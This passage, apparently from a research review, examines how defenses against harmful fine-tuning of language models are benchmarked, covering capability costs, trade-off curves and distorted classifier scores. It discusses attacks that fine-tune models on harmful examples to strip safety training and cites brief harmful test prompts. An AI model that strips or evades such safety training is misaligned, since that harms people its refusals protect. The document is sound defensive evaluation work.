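M* is the defended model, M is the undefended one, D is a harmless dataset, and t₁ and t₂ are numbers of training steps. The minimum makes sense if f is a loss, but it should be a maximum if f is a score where higher is better. Suppose the undefended model needs 1,000 steps and ε is 100. A defended model that needs 1,080 steps passes, but one that needs 1,500 fails, even if it performs just as well in the end.

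Later work mostly omits the condition on speed. In their survey, Huang and colleagues use "stability" to mean performance on the customer's task after fine-tuning, and they set no limit on extra training steps. Fine-tune accuracy measures stability in this newer sense, so it can miss slower training.

Rosati and colleagues say that the model should do poorly on the chosen tasks before training and improve greatly with it. A large improvement makes it easier to see whether a defense blocks learning. A defense that blocked learning completely would lower the final score by only 2 points if training would otherwise raise it from 90 to 92, but by 60 points if training would raise it from 20 to 80.

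The five record-to-sentence tasks come from GEM, a public collection of text-generation benchmarks. The researchers trained Llama2-7B-chat, with and without RepNoise, for one pass over each training set. They scored the output from 0 to 1 with ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words it shares with a reference text. They then attacked each trained model with 1,000 harmful examples and measured its harmfulness, also from 0 to 1.

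| Task | ROUGE-1 before and after, undefended | ROUGE-1 before and after, RepNoise | Harmfulness after attack, undefended | Harmfulness after attack, RepNoise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViGGO (video games) | 0.19 → 0.83 | 0.20 → 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| E2E NLG (restaurants) | 0.20 → 0.74 | 0.25 → 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| DART (facts from tables) | 0.23 → 0.53 | 0.25 → 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| CACAPO (news reports) | 0.18 → 0.66 | 0.18 → 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
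| ConvWeather (forecasts) | 0.06 → 0.25 | 0.08 → 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

After training, the scores of the defended and undefended models never differ by more than 0.01. Training raised the undefended model's scores by between 0.19 and 0.64, so a serious obstacle to learning would have been visible. This is good evidence that RepNoise, at the strength tested, does not stop a model from learning tasks of this kind.

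The last two columns show how training on a harmless task affects the defense, which an accuracy score does not measure. After the same attack, the RepNoise model scored 0.08 for harmfulness without GEM training and 0.27 after training on CACAPO. Rosati and colleagues warn that harmless fine-tuning might undo the defense. A customer's ordinary data could therefore weaken the protection even when the usefulness scores show no problem.

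The test does not show when each model reached its final level, because both trained for the same number of steps and the paper compares only their scores before and after. If both had leveled off halfway through, RepNoise could have slowed learning considerably without changing the scores in the table. Measuring t₁ and t₂ from the definition would require scores from many points during training.

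ROUGE-1 can also give a high score to a wrong answer. If the reference is "The Mill is a cheap pub near the river" and the model writes "The Mill is not a cheap pub near the river", the usual version of the score is about 0.95. A high score mainly shows that the model has learned the expected wording, which is a small part of writing a sound legal or medical document.

To test stability, Rosati and colleagues ran general benchmarks without further training. RepNoise lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, from 0.46 to 0.45. Scores fell from 0.38 to 0.37 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and from 0.74 to 0.72 on ARC, a set of school science questions. Scores on two tests of everyday reasoning, HellaSwag and Winogrande, changed by 0.01 or less. The model evidently kept most of its general knowledge, but these benchmarks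 do not test whether it can learn more.

None of this involved film reviews, news topics or grade-school math, but later papers ran RepNoise on those tasks as a baseline. In the Booster paper, RepNoise lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on SST2 and 0.4 on AGNEWS, raised it by 0.9 on GSM8K, and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 3.8.

Those small losses are weak evidence of how RepNoise affects task performance when it works, because it hardly worked in the Booster paper. The harmful score on SST2 was 32.1 with RepNoise and 33.7 without it, and on GSM8K the RepNoise model was slightly less safe than the baseline. The RepNoise and Booster papers' setups differ in several ways. For example, Rosati and colleagues started from a chat model that Meta had already trained for safety, while Huang and colleagues aligned the plain model themselves.

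### The convention since 2024

Papers from October 2025 to October 2026 still use the small tasks, but increasingly add others. One of the newest, *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026), proposes a defense that rewrites the model's weights so that safety depends on relatively few coordinates, then freezes those coordinates during the customer's training.

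| Paper | Date | Small standard tasks | Other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues (Booster) | September 2024 | SST2, AGNEWS, GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
| *Adaptive Defense* | October 2025 | SST2, AGNEWS, GSM8K | AlpacaEval, GEM |
| Nguyen and colleagues (Antibody) | early 2026 | SST2, AGNEWS, GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
| *GradShield* | May 2026 | AGNEWS, GSM8K | SAMSum (chat summaries), ARC |
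| Kim and colleagues | October 2026 | GSM8K, AGNEWS | MATH (competition problems), MedQA (medical exam questions), ARC |

The SLDR paper, also from October 2026, adds a coding task. All five papers in the table use GSM8K, but the last two omit SST2, and Kim and colleagues report AGNEWS only in an appendix, as a check beyond reasoning tasks.

A task that suited earlier models may not suit newer ones. *GradShield* uses chat summarization as its main task, and training raised the score from 0.34 to 0.53, consistent with Rosati and colleagues' rule. On GSM8K, training with no defense lowered the newer model's score from 0.86 to 0.83, so a defense that prevented all learning would have looked like an improvement.

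Using the same task also doesn't keep the numbers comparable when other parts of the setup change. In the Booster paper, Lisa lowered GSM8K accuracy by 3.2 points. Kim and colleagues train all the weights instead of using LoRA, start from models already tuned for chat, and put five worked examples in each test prompt. In their runs, Lisa lowered GSM8K accuracy by 26.8 points on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 9.7 points on the 13-billion-parameter version, and 4.5 points on Gemma-2-9B.

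### Which kind of prediction the argument needs

Small standard tasks allow a fair comparison of defenses because they take little compute to run and have answer keys and shared baselines. The comparison doesn't need to predict results on other tasks unless a provider uses the winning defense for other customers. It must then at least predict how the defenses would rank on those customers' tasks. The Booster and Antibody papers agree on the ranking on GSM8K, which is encouraging but shows only that a ranking can be reproduced on the same task.

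Claims about the size of the loss require a further assumption. Huang and colleagues conclude from GSM8K and AlpacaEval that Booster extends to "more complicated fine-tuning tasks" and maintains accuracy. To apply this to a hospital or a bank, a provider has to assume that a small loss on these tasks means a small loss elsewhere. The paper's results for Lisa give little support to that assumption. As a share of the baseline score, Lisa lost about 1% on SST2, 3% on AGNEWS and 21% on GSM8K. If the loss on SST2 does not predict the loss on GSM8K, there is little reason to expect it to predict the loss on work with contracts.

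Researchers also assume that the trade-off curve has a similar shape across tasks whenever they tune a defense on one task and use the same setting on the rest. The Booster paper tests different strengths only on SST2, though it accepts that the best strength varies with the task. The RepNoise results on GEM can't show whether the curve's shape is similar across tasks, because they cover one defense at one strength. They don't bear on the ranking either, because Rosati and colleagues compared RepNoise with other defenses only on safety.

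A more modest use of small tasks is to screen out bad defenses. If a defense does serious damage on an easy task, a provider may reasonably skip a month of computing on harder ones. This reasoning applies better to Lisa's distance penalty than to RepNoise, whose damage probably depends more on the subject of the data than on its difficulty. The provider would also have to screen with the model it sells, because Lisa's loss on GSM8K varied a lot among Kim and colleagues' three models.

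## The case that these tasks are too easy to show what a defense costs

A small task can only reveal that a defense slows learning if the model has a lot to learn. On film reviews and news topics, much of Llama2-7B's gain from training seems to come from learning to answer with one word from a list. After that, its accuracy is already near the maximum, so a defense has to interfere with learning a lot before the score drops.

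### Learning to answer in one word

*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* reports that Llama2-7B, before any fine-tuning, scores 0% on SST2, 0% on AGNEWS, 2.7% on GSM8K and 4.2% on AlpacaEval. Random guessing would get about 50% on SST2, so the zero means that the model almost never gave an answer the grader could accept, not that it is bad at judging film reviews. Hu and colleagues similarly attribute the low scores to the specific output format that some tasks require and the complex reasoning that others, such as GSM8K, require.

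In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues tested a model that had been trained to refuse harmful questions but not yet trained on any customer data. Their prompt included the instruction to "respond only positive or negative".

| Task | Random guessing | Before customer training | After customer training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST2 | 50 | 17.6 | 93.8 |
| AGNEWS | 25 | 28.8 | 89.2 |
| GSM8K | about 0 | 2.2 | 20.2 |

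Training added 76.2 points on SST2. A model would gain 32.4 of those points just by learning to print one of the two labels, even if it chose between them at random. Gaining the rest requires telling praise from complaint, which a model trained on a large part of the internet can probably do before it is trained on any customer examples.

In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA models on SST2 and AGNEWS by putting solved examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of Llama2-7B, scored 74.0% on SST2 with one example and 95.4% with eight. That is slightly above the 94.8% that the undefended Llama2-7B reached in the Vaccine paper after 20 passes over 1,000 training examples. Adding a single example to the prompt raised the larger LLaMA-30B from 60.7% to 93.0% on SST2 and from 37% to 83% on AGNEWS.

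Two details complicate the comparison. Zhang and colleagues compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible labels, so the model can't lose points for a rambling answer. This probably explains why their scores without examples start above chance rather than at zero. Repeating a single example eight times gave only 82.0%, so the model must learn something besides the format from eight varied examples, such as where reviewers draw the line between lukewarm praise and lukewarm complaint.

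Fine-tuning results also suggest that these tasks are easy. Hu and colleagues trained a Booster-defended model on 900 harmful examples and only 100 film reviews, and it scored 91.5% on SST2. With 900 reviews it scored 93.2%, so the additional 800 reviews raised the score by only 1.7 points.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) makes this distinction for prompting, separating task recognition, where examples show a model which familiar task to do, from task learning, where the model picks up a new link between inputs and labels. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, test task learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, so that knowing what "positive" means is no help. Their experiments involve prompts, so the distinction applies to fine-tuning only by analogy. Still, a defense paper could easily relabel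 SST2 in the same way, and the score would then be slightly better evidence of whether the defended model can learn.

### What a loss of 1.8 points can hide

Vaccine appears to reduce Llama2-7B's accuracy very little. In the Vaccine paper's comparison across datasets, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.0% on SST2 (a difference of nine reviews out of 500), stayed at 89.2% on AGNEWS and fell from 23.4% to 22.4% on GSM8K.

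Huang and colleagues also varied the number of customer examples, so those nine reviews can be expressed as an amount of training data.

| Customer examples | SST2 accuracy, undefended | SST2 accuracy, Vaccine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 93.0 | 90.8 |
| 1,000 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| 1,500 | 95.6 | 94.6 |
| 2,000 | 95.8 | 94.4 |
| 2,500 | 95.8 | 95.2 |

The Vaccine model needed 1,000 examples to reach the accuracy that the undefended model reached with 500. With 2,500 examples, it scored between the undefended model's results at 1,000 and 1,500. By this measure, Vaccine roughly doubled the data the customer needed. Because the number of passes over the data was fixed, it also roughly doubled the number of updates, so Vaccine would fail any strict version of the trainability test.

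The factor of two is rough, because each score has a standard error of about one point, but the flatness of the curve matters more. Near the ceiling, an undefended model loses only 1.8 points when half its data is removed, so any defense that slows learning by a similar amount will seem to lower the score very little. Needing twice as much data wouldn't bother a customer with a million film reviews, but a law firm that has paid lawyers to annotate 500 contracts can't simply double that number.

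SST2 is too easy to show a moderate slowdown, while GSM8K is too noisy to show one on Llama2-7B. GSM8K is hard for this model, and training on it adds only about 18 points, so scores are low. With 500 test questions, each score has a standard error of nearly two points. Vaccine's one-point loss on GSM8K is therefore compatible with no loss or with a loss of about a fifth of the model's score.

### The same defense on Mistral-7B

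In the Lisa paper, Huang and colleagues ran Vaccine on Mistral-7B, an open model the same size as Llama2-7B. The table shows the results for both models, with the Llama2-7B results taken from the Vaccine paper. The percentages in brackets are the drop in score as a share of the undefended model's score.

| Task | Llama2-7B, undefended → Vaccine | Loss | Mistral-7B, undefended → Vaccine | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
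| SST2 | 94.8 → 93.0 | 1.8 (1.9%) | 93.92 → 81.77 | 12.2 (12.9%) |
| AGNEWS | 89.2 → 89.2 | 0 | 91.9 → 85.7 | 6.2 (6.7%) |
| GSM8K | 23.4 → 22.4 | 1.0 (4.3%) | 24.3 → 8.9 | 15.4 (63.4%) |
| AlpacaEval | 43.14 → 44.23 | none (1.1 gained) | 45.63 → 10.68 | 35.0 (76.6%) |

On Mistral-7B, Vaccine lowered the harmful score by only about four to six points on each task, but it cut the model's math score by nearly two thirds and its win rate on general instructions by more than three quarters.

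A provider that tested Vaccine on Mistral-7B with SST2 alone would have seen a 12-point drop on film reviews, which is too large to overlook. But a provider that took this to mean the model was about an eighth worse overall would have badly underestimated the damage to math and chat. Subtracting the 50 points available from guessing raises the SST2 loss to 28% of the model's skill, which is still less than half the relative loss on GSM8K. The same correction on AGNEWS gives a loss of only 9%.

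Vaccine may not be responsible for all of this, because the two halves of the table differ in more than the model. The Lisa paper used 10,000 alignment examples for 30 passes, and the Vaccine paper used 2,000 for 50. With the same batch size, the Lisa models received three times as many alignment updates. The Lisa paper also used more customer data on the two classification tasks, 5,000 examples instead of 1,000, and the share of harmful examples differed between the papers. These changes don't explain much by themselves, though, because Vaccine lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy in the Lisa paper by only 0.7 points on SST2 and 3.0 on GSM8K.

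So something about the combination of Vaccine and Mistral-7B went wrong, and the obvious possible cause is a poorly chosen strength. Vaccine's strength setting, ρ, is an absolute length, so the same ρ disturbs a model's embeddings more in relative terms if they are typically smaller. A value that suits Llama2-7B could therefore be much too strong for Mistral-7B. In the comparison that Hu and colleagues report, which uses ρ = 5 after a search over five values, Vaccine did little harm to SST2 accuracy on any of three models. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points on Llama2-7B and fell by 0.8 on Gemma2-9B and 2.3 on Qwen2-7B. Vaccine evidently doesn't ruin every model newer than Llama2. But since one value of ρ worked tolerably on all three models, it is also a bit less likely that ρ alone explains the result on Mistral-7B.

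If tuning caused the damage, the Mistral-7B figures exaggerate how much a careful provider would see. They would still show how unevenly damage from a single cause spreads across tasks, and that unevenness is what matters for interpreting SST2 scores.

Ordinary alignment is a second example of the same unevenness, and it doesn't involve ρ. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B without first teaching it any refusals. Compared with that model, the aligned but undefended one did about as well on SST2 (93.9% against 94.2%) and AGNEWS (91.9% against 91.5%), but worse on GSM8K (24.3% against 34.6%) and AlpacaEval (45.6 against 54.3). Alignment reduced the math score by 30% in relative terms, and neither classification task showed the loss. A poor learning rate for Mistral-7B could also have caused this, but the two classification tasks would not have shown that problem either.

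Harder tasks leave room for a larger loss to appear, but they don't always show one. In the Booster paper's four-task comparison, Vaccine left GSM8K accuracy on Llama2-7B unchanged. Lisa scored 4.2 points below the undefended model on GSM8K with Llama2-7B, but 3.7 points above it with Mistral-7B.

### A real trade-off curve on film reviews

The Vaccine paper's test of six values of ρ on SST2, all shown in the table, comes closer to a real frontier than most published results.

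| ρ | HS (lower is better) | FA (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 54.4 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | 56.8 | 95.0 |
| 1 | 54.4 | 94.4 |
| 2 | 49.0 | 93.6 |
| 5 | 46.2 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 44.2 | 89.0 |

No row beats another on both scores, so every setting is a defensible choice for some provider. The disturbance has no measurable effect up to ρ = 1. From ρ = 2 to ρ = 10, the harmful score falls by 4.8 points and film-review accuracy by 4.6, so the model loses about one point of accuracy for each point the harmful score drops.

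The price is better established than the purchase. With 500 test items for each score, the 4.6-point fall in accuracy is about two and a half standard errors, while the 4.8-point fall in HS is about one and a half. (This treats the runs as independent. Testing both models on the same items would narrow the errors somewhat.)

A provider using this table would probably choose ρ = 5, just before accuracy starts to fall quickly. If raising ρ slows learning, that fall should begin at a smaller ρ on tasks where the model is still improving when training stops. This test on film reviews alone can't confirm that, but stable accuracy on SST2 is weak evidence that the same settings would preserve accuracy on other tasks.

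### Whether anyone would still train for these tasks

The tasks date from a time when models needed training to do them. Today, a customer who wants film reviews sorted into positive and negative would write a prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that even in 2023, LLaMA-30B scored 96.4% on SST2 with four examples in the prompt. The smaller Llama2-7B, with no defense, reached about 95% after fine-tuning in the Vaccine and Lisa papers. A 2024 study by Krugmann and Hartmann found that models like GPT-4 can match or beat specialized sentiment classifiers without any examples, according to *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert, 2026).

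Current models do the same in languages with far less training text. *NEPSEE* (2026), a Nepali sentiment benchmark, compares language models given only instructions with smaller models trained for the task. With three labels, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.019 higher than the trained NepBERTa model, which scored 0.877 out of 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. So even for Nepali, a customer would gain little accuracy by training a specialist model.

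*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that researchers consider GSM8K saturated and are gradually retiring it, and finds errors in about 5% of its problems. *KisMATH* (2025) finds a lower rate of 2%, with 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions in a sample of 1,000. It checked problems where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the answer key. This method misses any error that o3 shares with the key, so 2% is probably an underestimate.

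Such errors may make up most of a strong model's remaining room for improvement. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) discusses a GSM8K problem with two possible readings, whose answer key follows the less natural one. Of 134 models, 107 chose the other reading, including every frontier reasoning model. On a problem like that, a defense that made a model worse could raise its score. As the GradShield results showed, ordinary training can also lower a newer model's GSM8K score, in which case there is no gain for a defense to reduce.

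One reasonable objection is that a company labeling millions of short texts a day may well prefer a small, cheap model trained for the task, and small models still have room to improve on harder versions of these tasks. In *GTA* (2025), Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning scored 46% on SST-5, where models rate film reviews on a five-point scale, and 51% when it reasoned first. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026), a review of the field, cites a comparison across 26 datasets in which large language models did adequately on simple sentiment tasks but worse than small fine-tuned models on complex ones.

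This objection supports training on labels in general, but not SST2 in particular. It also weakens the argument that researchers need easy tasks because a program can grade them. SST-5 also has an answer key, and so does *Op-Fed* (2025), a set of sentences from meetings of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, labeled for opinion and stance. On one of its tasks, the best of the untrained models, Claude Opus 4.1, got 61% right, only slightly better than always choosing the most common label. On another, the models got between 72% and 80%, while the best human score was 95%. Newer models may have closed part of the gap since 2025. Still, labels from professional text can be as easy to check as "positive" and "negative" and leave a model much more to learn.

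### What an easy task can still catch

Small tasks can still screen out bad defenses, because that doesn't require a sensitive test. The results for elastic weight consolidation (EWC) support this use. EWC is a 2017 method for keeping a network from forgetting old tasks while it learns new ones. As a defense, it adds a penalty during the customer's training when the weights move away from their aligned values. This resembles Lisa's distance penalty, but with a fixed reference point.

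In the Lisa paper, Huang and colleagues report that Llama2-7B scored 11.6% on SST2 with the EWC defense and 95.0% with no defense. EWC never exceeded 45.2% at any harmful ratio or dataset size they tried. Guessing would score about 50%, so 11.6% suggests that the model hadn't even learned to answer with a label. Sample answers in the Vaccine paper support this. Given a news item about television coverage of the Olympics, the EWC model wrote a short description of the Winter Games instead of the correct label, "Sports". Hu and colleagues found a similar failure in one variant of their own method. The weights of both harmless and harmful examples kept falling during training, so the model learned almost nothing from the customer's data and scored 0.00% on SST2.

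Easy tasks sometimes also show where performance collapses. Huang and colleagues combined Vaccine with EWC at several penalty strengths and measured accuracy on three tasks.

| EWC strength | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 93.8 | 89.2 | 20.2 |
| 10⁶ | 93.6 | 89.0 | 21.2 |
| 10⁹ | 92.2 | 88.0 | 19.4 |
| 10¹² | 54.4 | 58.6 | 6.2 |

On all three tasks, accuracy held up at a penalty of 10⁹ and collapsed at 10¹², so a provider that tuned the penalty on film reviews would also have avoided the setting that collapsed accuracy in math. This is the best evidence in these papers that an easy task can stand in for a harder one when a provider chooses a strength. But no strength between 10⁹ and 10¹² was tested, so GSM8K could have collapsed at a much weaker penalty than SST2 without the table showing it. At 10¹², the model lost 78% of what training had added on GSM8K, compared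 with about half on SST2 and AGNEWS.

Small tasks are an unreliable screen for defenses that reduce a model's performance without destroying it. In the Vaccine paper's comparison across datasets, EWC alone scored 87.4% on SST2, 7.4 points below the undefended model, which someone who cared a lot about safety might accept. But it lost 22.4 points on AGNEWS, and on GSM8K it scored 5.8%, about a quarter of the undefended model's 23.4%.

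Lisa's distance penalty, used without alignment steps, produced an even sharper contrast, with accuracy of 86.0% on SST2 and 4.2% on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues also tested a model that took only alignment steps and never trained on the customer's data, and it scored 3.6% on SST2 and 4.3% on GSM8K. The defended model had therefore learned to classify film reviews fairly well but had learned no measurable math. A provider that sees even a nine-point drop on SST2 should consider that the defense may be preventing the model from learning harder tasks at all.

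## Fixing a capability target first, and how short-answer tasks distort the safety score

Short-answer tasks can also distort the safety score. A model that has learned to reply with a single letter may keep doing so when researchers ask it how to poison a teacher, and the classifier that produces the harmful score then has to grade that letter. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, while testing their broader proposal that researchers should first choose training settings by how well the model does its intended task, and only then compare safety.

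### Choosing settings by the task

A fine-tuning job has many settings, such as the learning rate (which controls the size of each update), the number of passes over the data and the rank of the LoRA matrices. Customers normally try several combinations and keep the one that does best on held-out examples, but safety researchers often use a single combination that they choose themselves or copy from an earlier paper. Vishnubhotla and colleagues consider such choices arbitrary and argue that they make defenses hard to compare. The papers on SafeLoRA and SaLoRA, two widely cited defenses, differ in the layers they train, the LoRA rank, the learning rate, the number of passes, the harmful questions and the classifier.

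Training settings such as the learning rate can decide which defense performs best. *AsFT* (2025) compares its method with SafeInstr and BEA, two defenses that add special safety examples to the customer's data. Both worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and outside that range their harmful scores rose quickly. They are therefore of little use to a customer whose task needs a different learning rate, even if they did well in a paper.

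The older Llama2-7B experiments are open to the same criticism. In the Booster paper, the undefended model reached 15.2% on GSM8K. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, trained the chat version of Llama2-7B once through all 7,473 GSM8K training problems, raising its accuracy from 19.1% to 30.0%. The starting models differ, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, a customer who wanted a math model would be very unlikely to accept 15.2%, and a defense may reduce accuracy by a different amount in a model someone would use.

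The proposal is weaker when the task is easy. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models quickly reached high accuracy on the two short-answer tasks in their study. Several settings will then score about the same, so accuracy gives little basis for choosing between them.

### The experiment

The study covers four open models that their makers had already tuned for chat: Llama-1B and Llama-8B from Meta's Llama 3 family, and Qwen-4B and Qwen-8B from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family (the numbers give the parameter counts in billions). The researchers trained each model on five harmless datasets.

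| Dataset | What the model learns | Training examples | Average answer length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | school science, multiple choice | 2,201 | 1 |
| BoolQ | true-or-false questions about a passage | 9,064 | 4 |
| GSM8K | grade-school math with working | 7,473 | 288 |
| Science10k | harder science questions with reasoning | 8,500 | 339 |
| Alpaca | general instructions | 12,750 | 676 |

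(The paper labels these lengths as tokens. But "True" has four letters and "False" has five, so BoolQ's average of 4.38 looks like a count of characters.)

For each model and dataset, they tried two LoRA ranks, 16 and 64, and put the matrices on either two attention layers or all linear layers. These four settings gave 80 training runs in total. Each run lasted five passes, or epochs, and they tested the model after each one, evaluating 400 trained versions in all.

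The safety test has 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks. The main evaluator is Llama Guard 3, which labels each answer safe or unsafe. A second evaluator, from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, judges only whether the model complied with the request. The researchers also measured how coherent the answers were.

Accuracy was usually highest after the last pass, while safety generally worsened over the first one or two passes and then recovered. A study that arbitrarily stopped after one pass would therefore have measured many models before they had learned the task and near their least safe point. After the last pass, the two 8B models had about the same Llama Guard safety scores as before training.

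None of the datasets contained harmful examples, so the harmful ratio p was zero. The study is about customers who weaken a model's safety by accident, so its results may not hold under an attack.

### How a single letter gets a harmful score

The distortion starts with the training data, where every ARC answer is one letter, such as "C". Five passes through the data, with 16 examples per batch, take about 690 updates, and each update makes the model more likely to reply with only a letter. No example shows the model that other questions need other kinds of answer. After enough updates, the model also replies to safety prompts with single characters.

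Llama Guard then receives a harmful question paired with a meaningless answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues think such pairs are unlike anything in its training data. Their plot of its verdicts for one Qwen-4B model trained on ARC shows that Llama Guard labeled many of these answers unsafe. "Safe" would be the better label, because a bare "C" doesn't help someone who asks how to poison a person.

In one of their examples, the prompt asks Llama-8B for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder. Before training on BoolQ, the model opened with a refusal but then gave cleaning tips. After training, it answered "FALSE". Llama Guard labeled both answers unsafe, and they count equally in the harmful score, although only the first could help a murderer.

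Training on short-answer tasks can greatly increase the share of answers flagged as unsafe. Llama Guard flagged 27.0% of Qwen-4B's answers before training on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 48.7% at the checkpoint with the highest ARC accuracy, which is about 400 more of the 1,840 answers. For Qwen-8B the share rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. After reading some of the answers, Vishnubhotla and colleagues concluded that the increases reflected a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety. Among the Qwen-4B checkpoints, the less coherent the answers were, the more of them Llama Guard flagged.

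A safety classifier might flag a one-letter answer because it relies mostly on the question. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested five classifiers, several of them built to flag harmful prompts alone, on pairs of prompts and answers. Their F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.11 to 0.60 and rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 after retraining on the paper's labels. A classifier that relies mostly on the prompt would flag "C" after a request for poison. This explanation is a guess, because the paper didn't test one-letter answers.

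The score doesn't always rise. Qwen-4B's share of flagged answers fell from 27.0% to 5.2% after training on BoolQ, where the answers are also single words. The model may have become safer, or Llama Guard may have classified "True" as harmless where it had flagged "C". Someone would have to read the answers to find out. A one-word answer can also be unsafe, such as when a model replies "True" when asked whether women are unfit for senior jobs.

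### Whether SST2 and AGNEWS have the same problem

Vishnubhotla and colleagues didn't test SST2 or AGNEWS. Like ARC, both tasks train a model to answer with only a label. In the Lisa paper, Huang and colleagues used an SST2 prompt that explicitly instructs the model to do so. A model trained on SST2's film reviews could plausibly reply "negative" to a question about explosives.

However, two older results show no sign of inflated scores. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on SST2 with no harmful examples, and the harmful scores for the baseline and all four defenses were between 0.9 and 1.9. Eiras and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama2-7B to answer BoolQ questions with one word. After training, a classifier flagged none of its answers to one set of harmful prompts, the same as before, and 17% of its answers to another set, down from 19%.

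These low scores don't prove that the models were still refusing. If a model answered "negative" to every prompt and the classifier marked those answers harmless, its harmful score would be close to zero whether or not the model was safe.

The older experiments also used lower learning rates. The Booster paper used 0.00001 for the customer's training and Eiras and colleagues used 0.00002, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues used 0.0002. All three used LoRA, but the numbers of updates and the models differ too, so it isn't certain that the learning rate explains the contrast. The lower rates do make it more plausible that the Llama2 models could still write sentences.

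Harmful examples in the data probably also reduce the distortion. In the usual setup, the model trains on 100 harmful questions with prose answers, so it can learn to treat such questions differently from film reviews. In the Booster paper's default setting, the sample answers to a question about hiding a body are all full sentences. The distortion should therefore be worst at p = 0 and milder in the mixed-data runs that defense papers mostly rely on. The SLDR paper's scores are still worth checking, because it combines SST2 with Llama Guard 3.

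If this distortion occurs, it would make some defenses look better than they are. Suppose a defense does nothing for safety but slows the model's learning of the one-word format. The defended model keeps writing sentences, including its old refusals, while the undefended model answers "negative" and is flagged as harmful. The defense then gets a lower harmful score only because it interferes with learning, and on an easy task, accuracy might not drop noticeably.

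### How SafeLoRA works

Vishnubhotla and colleagues illustrated their approach by testing one defense, SafeLoRA, which repairs the model's weights after fine-tuning. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (*Safe LoRA*, 2024) designed it to require only two versions of the original model, one with safety training and one without, and no extra data or further training.

SafeLoRA first subtracts the weights of the unaligned model from those of the aligned one, layer by layer:

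V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

For Llama 2, W_aligned could come from Meta's chat model and W_unaligned from the pre-trained base model. Hsu and colleagues assume that V captures the directions in which safety training moved the weights, but V also contains everything else that chat training changed, such as the tendency to reply conversationally.

The customer's training adds an update ΔW to each layer. SafeLoRA computes the part of that update which lies in the directions of V:

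ĈΔW, where Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

It then measures the cosine similarity between ΔW and ĈΔW. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, SafeLoRA replaces the layer's update with its projection. Otherwise it leaves the update unchanged.

In an invented example, V is the single column (3, 4) and τ is 0.35. An update of (1, 1) projects to (0.84, 1.12). The similarity is 0.99, so SafeLoRA keeps the update. An update of (2, −1) projects to (0.24, 0.32). The similarity is only 0.18, so SafeLoRA replaces the update with its projection, which is less than a fifth as long. If the discarded part held what the model learned from the customer's data, the model loses it.

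Computing the inverse is slow, so Hsu and colleagues also offer VVᵀ/‖V‖, which takes 0.009 seconds to compute instead of 2.2. The size of its result depends on the size of V, so it isn't a true projection. In the example, it turns (2, −1) into (1.2, 1.6), which has the right direction but is five times too long. In their tests, the shortcut still did slightly better than the exact formula on both safety and usefulness.

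Measurements in the SafeLoRA paper suggest that the defense reduces task performance only slightly. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on 1,000 chat summaries and 100 harmful examples, SafeLoRA lowered its harmfulness rating from 2.63 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 5, and its summary score fell from 50.7 to 49.8. SafeLoRA projected about 11% of the layers in this test, and projecting more tended to lower the summary score further. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained only on harmless data, SafeLoRA lowered the summary score by 1.4 points.

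### What SafeLoRA cost on four tasks

For each model and task, Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the most accurate ordinary LoRA checkpoint with the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Llama-1B | Llama-8B | Qwen-4B | Qwen-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | +0.8 |
| BoolQ | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
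| GSM8K | −3.1 | −0.7 | +6.3 | +4.8 |
| Science10k | −8.0 | −4.1 | +1.5 | −1.8 |

A provider that tested SafeLoRA on Llama-8B with ARC and BoolQ would have found almost no loss of accuracy, but on Science10k it lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 69.9%. Given the size of the test sets, only four of the sixteen changes are more than two standard errors from zero, and all four are on tasks where the model writes out its reasoning.

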